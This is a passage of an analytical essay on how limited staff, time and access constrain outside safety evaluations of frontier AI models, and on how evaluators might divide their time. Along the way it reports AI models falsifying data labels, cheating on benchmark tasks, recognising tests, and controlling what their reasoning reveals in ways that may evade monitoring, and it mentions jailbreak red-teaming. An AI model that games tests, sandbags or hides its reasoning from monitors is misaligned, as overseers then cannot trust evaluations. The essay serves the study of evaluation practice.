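| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

The EU's 2025 code of practice considers a window of at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 came close. METR got access on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released the model 20 business days later, on 7 August, though METR's evaluation took three of those four weeks. AISI had three business days with Claude Opus 4.6, 15% of the 20 days in the code.

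The table compares different evaluators doing different work, so the drop from weeks in the summer of 2025 to days in 2026 does not establish a decline. METR's windows got longer during 2025 before getting shorter again. Short windows also aren't new, since METR had only six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Many system cards give no duration, and it is not known whether those windows were longer. I conclude only that windows of about a week have been common for two years and fall well short of the recommended 20 working days.

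Some evaluators have also reported what they didn't have time to do. For Astra, AISI built a new test of whether the model would attack outside software suppliers during a cyber exercise. It also completed four simpler evaluations of how easily an overseer could monitor the model's reasoning, but not the versions in which the model acts over many steps. As a result, AISI knew that Astra was much better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, but was less sure how much this would help the model evade monitoring in practice. AISI said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

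Apollo's tests of Astra show that computing power was not always what limited evaluators. Apollo ran the model 30,000 times in one simulated research task alone. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of the 10,000 runs under ordinary conditions, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under test. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of how it would behave otherwise, and another 30,000 runs in the same environment wouldn't make that evidence stronger. Apollo would probably have needed environments that were more convincing, which take staff time to build.

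The clearest public case of a declined assessment also involves Apollo. Anthropic gave Apollo a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, ahead of the launch on 5 February. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. miclchen adds that Apollo had less time to test than these dates suggest. Apollo may have been right to decline, because a formal verdict from a hurried test could have reassured people without good reason.

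OpenAI said that it had fixed the weakness behind the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. Transformer reported that AISI could not properly test that final version, but did not give the reason. When an evaluator finds a problem late in the testing window, there is no time left for the work that follows, so an evaluator may run out of time because it did its job well.

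There are probably other, unreported cases. A developer has little reason to announce that an evaluator turned it down, and METR treats its relationships with developers as confidential. Evaluators may also mention limited time as a routine precaution, so such a caveat doesn't necessarily mean that the test suffered.

### The releases of early September 2026

Developers tend to launch models close together rather than spread them over the year, which makes demand for evaluators harder to meet. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

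If each developer had given evaluators the 20 working days before its launch, the windows for Fable 5.1 and Astra would have overlapped on 18 days, compared with only one if the windows had been three working days long. Short windows make evaluators look less crowded, but each model gets less testing. A developer or regulator that lengthened the windows to 20 days would improve the tests of models that launch alone, but increase competition for staff whenever launches cluster.

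Little's law gives a rough estimate of the average load. AISI has tested about 15 models a year. If each test took 20 of the roughly 250 working days in a year, AISI would be testing an average of 1.2 models at a time. If each took three days, the average would be about 0.2. AISI therefore doesn't seem to have too many models to test on average, although some need far more staff than others. In a week like the first week of September, the load could be three or four times the average.

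Even so, the launch dates alone don't show that a model went untested. The four models needed different amounts of work, since Flash is Google's lighter line, and they didn't all rely on the same evaluators. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and METR was among the outside testers. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* also mentions Trajectory Labs, which spent 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to get past the safeguards; 10a Labs, which tried another 6,700 prompts; and Gray Swan, which ran an automated attacker. Astra's outside testers included AISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan. Of all these testers, only Gray Swan clearly worked on both models, and much of its work is automated.

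That week, OpenAI's system card for Astra reported outside testing of the model's biological and cyber capabilities but not of AI self-improvement, the field in which METR had just tested Anthropic's model. METR may have been too busy to test Astra as well, but it may have preferred other work, or OpenAI may not have asked. The reason isn't in the card, so the missing test isn't clear evidence of crowding.

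AISI tested Astra but not Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Anthropic had reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1, so the missing test may not mean that AISI lacked the capacity to test both models. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays the Financial Times' report that the decision caused concern in the British government and at AISI. AISI would have had less reason for concern if it had no staff free to test the model. Anthropic hasn't confirmed its reasons.

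Evaluators can avoid clusters if they choose their own dates. METR's pilot assessment of risks from AI agents used inside companies ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessments like this much more promising for risks from misalignment than assessing a single model at its public release. METR bases this view on the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access, but a fixed period also lets an evaluator plan its staffing. However, a model finished in April has to wait for the next round, and its developer may release it before then.

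### Too few evaluators, late access and restricted access

Testing can be limited for at least three reasons. There may be too few evaluators, so those who could have tested the model were testing another. The developer may have given access too late, so there were enough staff but too few days. Or the developer may have restricted access, making certain tests impossible regardless of staff or time. In all three cases the public sees a short section in a system card, perhaps with a caveat, but the evaluators' internal records would look quite different in each case.

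| Cause | What the records would show | What would deepen the test |
|---|---|---|
| Too few evaluators | Staff at work on other models while access was open, and deeper tests in quiet months | More staff, or fewer models at once |
| Late access | Staff ready before access began and fully occupied afterwards, with thin tests even in quiet months | An earlier start or a later launch |
| Restricted access | Whole tests missing because they need something the developer withheld, with time left for others | Fuller access |

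Records like these aren't public, but outsiders can compare how long different evaluators had with the same model. AISI, CAISI and Apollo have separate staff and budgets, so if all of them had very little time with a model, the most likely explanation is the developer's timetable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this pattern, since AISI and Apollo each had less than a week with it and Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice". Claude Opus 4.6 and Astra fit less well, because the evaluators' testing periods differed or weren't all published. A busy month could also strain every evaluator at once, so the evidence would be stronger if the same developer gave equally little time when no other developer was releasing a model.

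Late and restricted access can affect the same test. Apollo had only three days with Astra, and only two of them with the high-throughput access it needed for thousands of runs. It also lacked access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber-attacks. A shortage of staff did not cause either gap in the reasoning data, and a longer window alone would not have supplied what was missing.

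Mythos 5.1 is the extreme case of restricted access. The reason AISI couldn't check GPT-5.5's final safeguards is still unclear. The final version may have been ready just before launch, OpenAI may not have offered it, or AISI's team may have moved on to another model. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct, and either OpenAI or AISI could have ruled out two of them in one sentence.

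The best evidence of a shortage of evaluators would be an evaluator turning down a developer that had offered full access and enough time. None of the cases here shows this. Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest, but Apollo had less than two weeks, and developing new experiments might have taken longer than that with any number of staff. The public cases are therefore better evidence that late and restricted access leads to thin testing than that a shortage of evaluators does. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because there is usually no public record when a developer can't find an evaluator.

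The causes of congestion can also affect one another. An evaluator without guaranteed dates can't keep people free for a model that might not arrive, so it assigns them to research and then seems short-staffed when the model comes. Extra staff can partly make up for late access, because twelve people can do more in three days than six can, at least until they reach a step that can't start until the previous one is finished.

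A test can be inconclusive for other reasons too. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one without its usual refusals, along with the model's raw chain of thought. METR still couldn't produce a robust estimate of the length of software task the model can complete, because the model cheated so often. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR did not blame a lack of time or access. More staff might have repaired some of the tasks, but METR mainly lacked tests that a capable model couldn't exploit.

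A charge or quota on submissions would allow deeper testing if evaluators are overloaded, because they could spend more time on each remaining model. But if tests are short because evaluators are waiting for developers to give them access, fewer submissions would only reduce the number of models tested, with each still tested for as few days as before.

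## What limits the growth of capacity

If a government doubles an evaluator's budget, the amount of testing won't double within a month. The evaluator can buy computing power fairly quickly, but it may need months to recruit specialists and design new tests. Some of the money also goes on replacing old tests, which lose their value as models improve.

### How a test suite loses its value

Esposito and Zhang, whose result on private underinvestment concerned how much a producer spends on tests, also model why tests need continual spending. They treat the score $s_i$ of model $i$ as an imperfect measure of its true quality $q_i$:

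$$s_i = q_i + \xi_i + \frac{\epsilon_i}{B}$$

Here $B$ is the test's validity, $\epsilon_i$ is random error, and $\xi_i$ is a systematic bias, which can arise when a developer has trained the model on the questions. When validity falls, random error affects the score more, so the score is less informative about the model (Proposition 1). If $B$ halves, the typical random error doubles.

Validity is the sum of what the individual questions or tasks, called items, contribute:

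$$B = \sum_j \omega_j\,\phi(\theta_j - c)\,(1 - z_j)$$

Item $j$ has weight $\omega_j$ and difficulty $\theta_j$, and $c$ is the capability of the strongest models. The term $z_j$ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers have trained on the item or tuned their models to it. The function $\phi$ peaks at zero, so an item separates the best models most clearly when its difficulty is close to their capability. They all pass items that are much easier and fail items that are much harder. As models improve, the easy items stop contributing and the suite depends on its hardest ones (Proposition 2).

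Suppose a suite has 20 items of equal weight at five levels of difficulty, with 6, 6, 4, 3 and 1 items from the easiest level to the hardest. An item counts fully if its level matches that of the strongest models, half if it is one level away, and not at all otherwise. No developer has trained on any of the items.

| Level of the strongest models | Items that count fully | Items that count half | Validity | Random error, compared with level 2 |
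|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 8.5 | 1.3 times |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 5.5 | 2 times |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4.4 times |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 22 times |

When the strongest models reach level 5, 16 of the suite's 20 items contribute nothing. If the questions leak while models are at level 4 and every $z_j$ rises to 0.5, validity falls from 5.5 to 2.75, about as much as it would if the models advanced another full level.

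In Proposition 3, which concerns the cost of replacement, Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of making an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty. Since a new item is useful only near the frontier, each round of replacements costs more per item than the last. If a level-1 item in the example costs 1 and the cost doubles with each level, the original suite cost 74. Once models reach level 5, evaluators need nine more level-5 items to bring validity back to 11, and these cost 144, nearly twice as much as the whole original suite. One level later, they need six level-6 items, which cost another 192.

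The model covers only one part of safety evaluators' work, which is telling strong AI models apart. Evaluators often want to know whether an AI model can do a specific dangerous thing, and a test item that every leading model passes can still show this for a smaller or cheaper one. For example, a cyber range that the best models have solved is still a good test of a new model that anyone can download. Losing the ability to tell strong models apart matters more when evaluators need to know how far a model's abilities exceed a known dangerous level, or whether they still fall short of a more dangerous one.

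### The wage data from micro1

Esposito and Zhang support their assumption about costs with pay data from the talent platform micro1. On average, professionals there earned 15 to 25% more per hour for AI training and evaluation work than in their main jobs. Those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35 to 50% more, while those doing routine tasks earned almost no premium. After allowing for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

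This is limited evidence about AI safety testing. The professionals work in law, medicine, engineering and finance, and we can infer little from what a platform pays a lawyer to write a hard legal question about the cost of hiring someone who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. The data also cover only people who took the work, so they don't show how many jobs went unfilled. Outsiders can't yet check the figures because the paper is unpublished.

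The premium is also fairly modest. An extra 28 percentage points raises the cost of an hour's work by about a quarter, whereas costs in my example double with each level. If replacement costs rise that steeply, most of the increase has to come from the extra hours that harder items take.

### METR's suite at its ceiling

METR's tasks show how those hours add up. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the human working time for tasks the model should complete on half of its attempts. It runs the model on many tasks, fits a curve that relates success to human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The estimate is reliable only if the suite has enough tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon.

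In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's progress report for December to February already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, update log).

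If the five longest tasks count equally, one faulty task can move the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR runs each task six times, but repeating a task adds limited information. On tasks close to GPT-5's limit, for example, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Thirty runs on five tasks are therefore much weaker evidence than single runs on thirty tasks.

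With so few hard tasks, the estimates also depend more on the statistical method. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. The human times are also uncertain because they often rest on a few attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that counting failed human attempts would raise the time horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, though AI wrote almost all of its code. The suite may therefore be a better guide to the pace of progress than to what a particular model can do.

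Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for a machine. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks using data from 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for them. Above that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily each time the human time doubles. Adding more tasks within the range would therefore enlarge the suite but add few new levels of difficulty.

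METR could extend the suite with longer tasks, but people have to complete each one to measure how long it takes. METR's testers are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. If three of them each complete the same 16-hour task, that takes 48 hours of work, so 20 such tasks take 960 hours, or 24 working weeks. Twenty 64-hour tasks would take four times as much work. Time horizons have doubled roughly every four months, so going from 16 to 64 hours would keep the suite useful for about eight months longer. The cost of timing a task doubles when its length doubles. Proposition 3 assumes this steep rise, but the micro1 wages don't show it.

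### What METR has published since

METR has since relied more on methods that take a lot of skilled people's time. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to find out whether it would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. The evaluation used just five tasks, over 10 business days of access. One was a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR described the evaluation as preliminary.

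Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a broader study of the same question, published on 5 November, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That is 44 staff weeks on one developer if they worked full time. They concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so few outsiders can judge how much the study established.

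Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests of abilities relevant to AI research and development and described these abilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite. METR has therefore started to replace tasks that are no longer useful, but open-ended tasks are harder to score automatically, so they are likely to need more staff time with each use.

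Another new method needs human participants for every comparison. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. METR can reuse the script to compare later models, but it will need new participants because earlier ones already know what to try.

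### Experts, clearances and computing power

Developers often want to hire the same people who can design such tests. METR said in early 2026 that it was investing heavily in hiring. OpenAI recorded a 77% rise in contributions to safety and alignment work between January and September that year, which it attributed partly to recruitment, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. If evaluators and developers raise salaries to compete for the same few specialists, part of any new budget goes to higher pay for existing experts. Higher pay may eventually attract people from neighbouring fields, but they will need training, usually from experts who are already busy.

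Evaluators also need access to developers before they can use their skills. Taylor recalls that the team he helped set up at NIST in 2023 was excellent but small, and had neither the money nor the access to work inside and alongside the developers. More money alone would not have given the team that access.

The need for security clearance further reduces the number of people who can do this work. The June 2026 executive order relies on classified tests, which only people with clearance can run. In the US, clearance requires a background investigation and is normally open only to citizens, so an institute can't quickly fill those posts with foreign experts, however much it pays. It is unclear how much this has slowed hiring. Taylor wants CAISI to run a public tier of evaluations alongside the classified ones, which would let specialists without clearance contribute.

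Computing power is easier to buy, but long tests use a lot of it. Evaluators don't publish comparable costs, but OpenAI's spending on its own researchers gives a rough idea of what long-running AI agents can cost. TechRadar reports that the median was $2,400 a day per researcher in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. The October rate comes to $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. At that rate, CAISI's $10m a year would pay for the agents of about 17 researchers, with nothing left for salaries. Evaluators may use agents far less heavily, but a fixed budget will buy fewer long runs if their cost keeps rising.

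### Disputes over who counts as independent

Some qualified people may be unacceptable to one side or another. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, so the dispute is about personal ties, not funding.

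Critics have also objected to evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has helped fund work on AI risk. Someone with friends at a developer might be too lenient, while someone from a movement worried about AI might be too ready to find danger. An evaluator that has to satisfy both sets of critics will have few candidates to hire.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to testing models. Both sides could be right, because a former developer employee brings knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere but may still have friends at the company or own shares in it. The capacity lost to a conflict-of-interest rule depends on how it treats such people. Suppose 12 of an evaluator's 30 specialists used to work for the same developer.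 If the rule bars them from testing only that developer's models, 18 specialists can still test those models and all 30 can test everyone else's. If it bars them from testing any frontier model, the evaluator loses 40% of its specialists for that work.

Bringing in other organisations could ease the shortage. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients and presumably has many staff with clearance. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and neglect questions such as how often a model writes insecure code. Such contractors could add staff quickly, though it isn't clear how many of them can draw out the full abilities of a frontier model. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. That would add many experts, but the companies are unlikely to agree because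 they compete fiercely.

### Whether automation makes evaluation non-rival

The main counterargument is that software will soon make evaluators' time much less important. Once someone has written a test, a thousand evaluators can run copies of it. AI agents can run tests at night, read the records and perhaps write the next set of questions. If evaluation involved nothing more, serving one more developer would cost little beyond computing power, and evaluation would be nearly non-rival.

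Part of this has already happened with AISI's Inspect framework, which METR and others now use. But evaluators still have to fit the framework to particular models. When METR moved to the new suite and software, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some were no longer publicly available or were too far from the frontier to be worth re-estimating, and others would have needed significant changes to the program that lets them use tools.

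METR's description of one evaluation shows which steps still need people. Once staff have set up access and adjusted the harness, they launch about 1,000 runs. In theory these finish in about a day, though staff often have to repair tasks and restart them. Keyword searches and AI models then flag runs in which the tested model may have cheated, staff look for more by hand, and several people check the flagged runs. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. If the runs took no time, METR would save roughly a tenth to a fifth of the working days.

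Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) gives a similar proportion for evaluations as a whole, with running the tests often taking only about 10% of the effort. Developing one good suite can occupy a small team for months. Eliminating the work of running tests would therefore save about 10% of the total effort, while halving all the other work would save about 45%. This rough figure dates from late 2024, and long agent runs have probably raised the share since. Even so, automation will add much more capacity if it helps people design tests and interpret results than if it only speeds up the runs.

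AI systems help evaluators interpret test results. In 2025, METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review turned up many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR said that extending the approach to stronger models would take considerable work. It has since improved its automated monitors and begun to study whether models could tamper with evaluations. If models could do this, evaluators would have to check the AI reviewer as well as the model under test.

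Test design has been harder to automate. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. This directly tested the claim that AI can replenish a test suite, although the judges all came from one organisation. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task where results can't be checked automatically.

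Better models may change this quickly. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help in October, twice the share in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the software that serves models to users. OpenAI says they still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes. OpenAI is reporting on its own systems, but its account fits METR's finding that judgement is the weak point.

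Relying on automation could also change what evaluators measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests a machine can score favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and so overstate what AI can do in practice. If evaluators expand mainly by adding such tests, they could run many more of them and still know little about how a model behaves when instructions are vague or the goal changes halfway through.

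Evaluators can't safely share live test questions either. Taylor defends public testing methods by noting that cryptographers publish the algorithms that protect federal systems, but users of those algorithms keep their keys secret, and live questions are more like the keys. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing how an evaluator produces, checks and retires its questions while protecting the questions themselves. The software and procedures can then be free to all, but someone has to keep writing and guarding new questions.

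### Cheaper tests and more testing

Even if automation reduces the staff time each test needs, staff may be as busy as before because they run more tests. Suppose evaluators run ten tests on each model and checking the results of each test takes two staff days, for a total of 20 days. If a new tool halves the checking time, the same ten tests take 10 days, but 20 tests take 20 days, as before, and 30 tests take 30.

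Automation can be well worth buying even when it doesn't shorten anyone's working week. If staff run 20 tests instead of 10 in the same hours, the amount of testing doubles, although their time is still rival.

No public records show how evaluators' hours changed after a test began to take less time. METR's shift towards open-ended tasks and long visits isn't a clean example, because METR also needed new methods for models that had outgrown the old ones. The evidence is better that evaluators have uses for any time they save. METR has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time-horizon measurement, explaining that its capacity is limited and that it can't promise to cover every notable release. While such gaps remain, faster testing is more likely to reduce the number of unmeasured models than to leave staff with time to spare.

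## How to divide evaluator time among developers

Evaluators who can't cover every notable release have to decide which models to leave out and how long to spend on the rest. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that the pace of AI development and soaring computing costs were putting evaluators under pressure, just as models were becoming harder to measure. If the purpose of testing is to protect the public, each additional week of testing should go to the model where it is likely to prevent the most harm.

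### What one more week is worth

The expected value of one more week on a model follows the same logic as that of a whole test:

$$V = q \times a \times H,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the week turns up something new, $a$ is the chance that the finding changes a decision, and $H$ is the harm averted by the change, less what the change costs. A finding is new if neither the developer nor another evaluator already has it.

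A week of evaluator time can sometimes avert more harm if it is spent on a model other than the most dangerous one. Suppose three evaluators have already tested the year's most capable model. Another week of testing has a 5% chance of finding something new, the developer would act on half of such findings, and each one acted on would avert 400 units of harm. The expected harm averted is 0.05 × 0.5 × 400, or 10 units. Another developer has a weaker model that no outsider has tested. A week on that model has a 30% chance of finding something new, the developer is just as likely to act, and each finding acted on would avert 100 units of harm, so the expected harm averted is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100, or 15 units.

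The chance of changing a decision also depends on who reports the finding. AISI seems to have more influence than CAISI, and Transformer notes that AISI's work feeds into British regulation. If both institutes could test a model equally well, a week of evaluator time would probably achieve more at AISI.

Evaluators can estimate $q$ from how often recent weeks of testing found something, and $a$ from how the developer responded to earlier findings. They mostly have to guess the harm averted.

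### Fourteen weeks and three developers

An evaluator has 14 staff weeks to divide among three developers, which I'll call Alder, Birch and Cedar. The harm averted by $t$ weeks of testing is $3\sqrt{t}$ for Alder, $2\sqrt{t}$ for Birch and $\sqrt{t}$ for Cedar. Alder's model is the most dangerous, and each further week of testing on any model averts less harm than the week before.

If a developer has weight $w$ and its model already has $t$ weeks of evaluator time, a little more time is worth $w/(2\sqrt{t})$ per week. The best split makes this value the same for all three developers, since otherwise the evaluator could gain by moving time from one model to another. At 9, 4 and 1 weeks, the value is 0.5 for each.

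| Split | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 9 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Equal shares | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 13.0 |
| Everything to the riskiest | 14 | 0 | 0 | 11.2 |

In this example, giving every developer equal time regardless of how dangerous their models are loses only about 7% of the possible value. Giving all the time to Alder, which has the most dangerous model, loses 20%.

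The evaluator's estimates don't have to be very accurate. If the evaluator confuses Alder with Birch and gives Alder 4 weeks and Birch 9, the total is 13, about the same as under equal shares. If it gets the whole order backwards, the total falls to 10.

The square root makes short tests look good because it gives so much value to the first days on any model. But if each test starts with a week of set-up that finds nothing, the evaluator does slightly better by dropping Cedar (12.5) than by testing all three (12.4). Evaluators may need to concentrate their time on even fewer models when testing for deception, since Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra weren't enough to produce substantial evidence about its alignment.

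### Developers that ignore findings

If Alder acts on only one finding in three, its weight falls from 3 to 1, and the best split becomes about 2.3 weeks for Alder, 9.3 for Birch and 2.3 for Cedar. The total value is 9.2, compared with 8 under the old split.

This result is perverse because Alder has escaped three-quarters of its scrutiny by ignoring findings, while its model is as dangerous as before. A developer that sees testing as a nuisance would have a reason to be unresponsive. Developers that value the findings, or the credit for being tested, would still have a reason to respond, and while testing is voluntary, most that submit models presumably value it somewhat. The perverse incentive would be much stronger if the law made testing compulsory.

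As a remedy, the evaluator could promise Alder its nine weeks whether or not it acts on the results. If Alder doesn't change its behaviour, the promise reduces total value by 1.2. But Alder can no longer reduce the scrutiny it receives by ignoring results, and if it starts to act on just under half of the findings instead of a third, the gain makes up for the loss.

Publication is another remedy. Other people can then act on a finding when the developer won't, so Alder's weight falls by less. Evaluators should therefore insist most firmly on the right to publish when testing models from the developers least likely to act on findings. CAISI can't do this while the White House bars it from publishing its assessments.

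### Six rules compared

Few evaluators could calculate the best split, so most need a simpler rule. The table applies six rules to the same three developers. The results for first come, first served and for the lottery are based on each developer asking for nine weeks, so the developer served first gets nine, the second gets five and the third gets none.

| Rule | Value, out of 14 | Fairness | Ease of gaming | Effect on competition |
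|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 7.5 to 13.5 | Same rule for all, but rewards early notice | Easy | Favours developers with regular launches |
| Equal shares | 13.0 | Equal for developers, not for the people at risk | Easy if shares go to models, harder if to companies | Helps newcomers |
| Two risk tiers | 13.7 | Similar treatment for similar risks | Moderate | Burdens the leaders |
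| Lottery | 10.5 on average | Equal chances | Hard, if extra entries are barred | Neutral but unpredictable |
| Auction or priority fee | 10 to 14 | Favours those who can pay | Hard to cheat, easy to outbid | Favours rich developers |
| Evaluator's choice | Up to 14 | Depends on the reasons | Open to lobbying | Favours familiar developers |

Allocating time first come, first served works well only if the most dangerous model happens to arrive first. A developer can also reserve weeks of testing long before it knows what its model will be able to do, then use them on whatever it has ready. Evaluators could limit this by cancelling a booking when the promised model doesn't arrive, but large companies that release models every few months would still find it easier to get time than a start-up with one launch would.

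Dividing evaluator time equally leaves little to argue about, because no one has to estimate how dangerous each model is. But someone still has to decide whether the shares go to models or to companies. If every model gets a share, a company can double its time by submitting two variants of the same model. Giving each company one share prevents this, but a company with five dangerous models then gets no more time than a company with one harmless model.

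The risk tiers in the table give eight weeks to the riskiest developer and three to each of the others. This split achieves nearly as much as the best one, and the evaluator only has to identify the riskiest developer. If it picks Birch by mistake, the value falls to 12.6, slightly below the value of equal shares. The main weakness is that developers may try to stay in a lower tier, for instance by training with slightly less computing power than the threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes judging models on several measures and using the highest tier that any of them indicates, so a developer would have to stay under every threshold. Developers would have a strong motive to avoid the top tier if it meant delay. Analysts told Hindustan Times that the US executive order could change how companies plan releases, if companies worry that officials will judge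 a model risky and slow its release.

A lottery wastes evaluators' time on harmless models, but developers can't easily sway it by lobbying. It can deter carelessness, since a developer that can't predict which of its models will be tested has a reason to prepare all of them. Random selection would also help evaluators learn what their testing achieves, because they could later compare tested models with similar untested ones. An evaluator could get these benefits without allocating all 14 weeks by lottery, by reserving one or two weeks for random checks and using a draw to choose between models of similar risk.

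Leaving the choice to the evaluator comes closest to present practice. The evaluator can consider information that no fixed rule would cover, such as an odd result from a developer's previous model. But it may favour developers whose cooperation it needs, or models that interest its researchers. A new developer is also at a disadvantage because the evaluator has no contract with it and no experience of its systems.

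Risk tiers seem the best starting point, as long as the evaluator can depart from them and later publishes its reasons for doing so. The tiers achieve most of the possible value without precise estimates, and published reasons would make favouritism easier to notice.

### Auctions and the drug regulator's vouchers

An auction gives time to the developer that will pay most for it, usually the one that would lose most from a delay. Very capable models may be both dangerous and profitable, but the most commercially urgent model is not always the most dangerous. Suppose Cedar is racing a competitor to market, and the developers' bids therefore give Alder 1 week, Birch 4 and Cedar 9. The total is 10, well below the 13 from equal shares. A fixed fee for jumping the queue has the same problem.

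The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies buy and sell priority in drug review. Since 2007, a company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease can receive a priority review voucher. Congress later extended the vouchers to drugs for rare childhood diseases and to some defences against biological and other threats. The holder can sell the voucher to another company or use it on a different drug, which the FDA then aims to review in about six months instead of ten.

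In 2014 Regeneron and Sanofi bought a voucher for $67.5 million and used it on Praluent, a cholesterol drug. Amgen had already applied for approval of a competing drug, Repatha, but the FDA approved Praluent in July 2015, about a month before Repatha. That year AbbVie paid $350 million for another voucher. These companies were paying for earlier sales, so their payments are not evidence that patients needed those drugs most urgently.

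The FDA already gives priority, without a voucher, to drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatment, so a voucher is useful mainly for a drug that the FDA would not have prioritised on medical grounds. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported FDA officials' view that the vouchers interfered with the agency's ability to set its public health priorities. In 2020 the office reported that the few studies of the vouchers had found little or no effect on drug development.

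Congress created the vouchers to reward research on neglected diseases, not to allocate reviewers' time, so the studies don't test an auction directly. The sales do show what companies buy when priority is for sale. An auction would also work differently for AI, because a company can release a model without an outside test but can't sell a new drug in the US without FDA approval. Unless customers or the law required the test, a developer would have little reason to bid. METR couldn't hold an auction under its present policy, since it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

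### Ordering a queue

When an evaluator has agreed to do several jobs and can do only one at a time, it still has to choose the order. If each job has a steady cost of delay, the total cost is lowest when the evaluator starts with the job that has the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{cost of delay per week}}{\text{weeks needed}}.$$

Suppose job A is a full evaluation of a model already in use. It takes six weeks, and the public suffers 6 units of harm each week until it is finished. Job B is a check on whether a developer has repaired another model's safeguards. It takes two weeks, and the public suffers 4 units of harm each week until it is finished.

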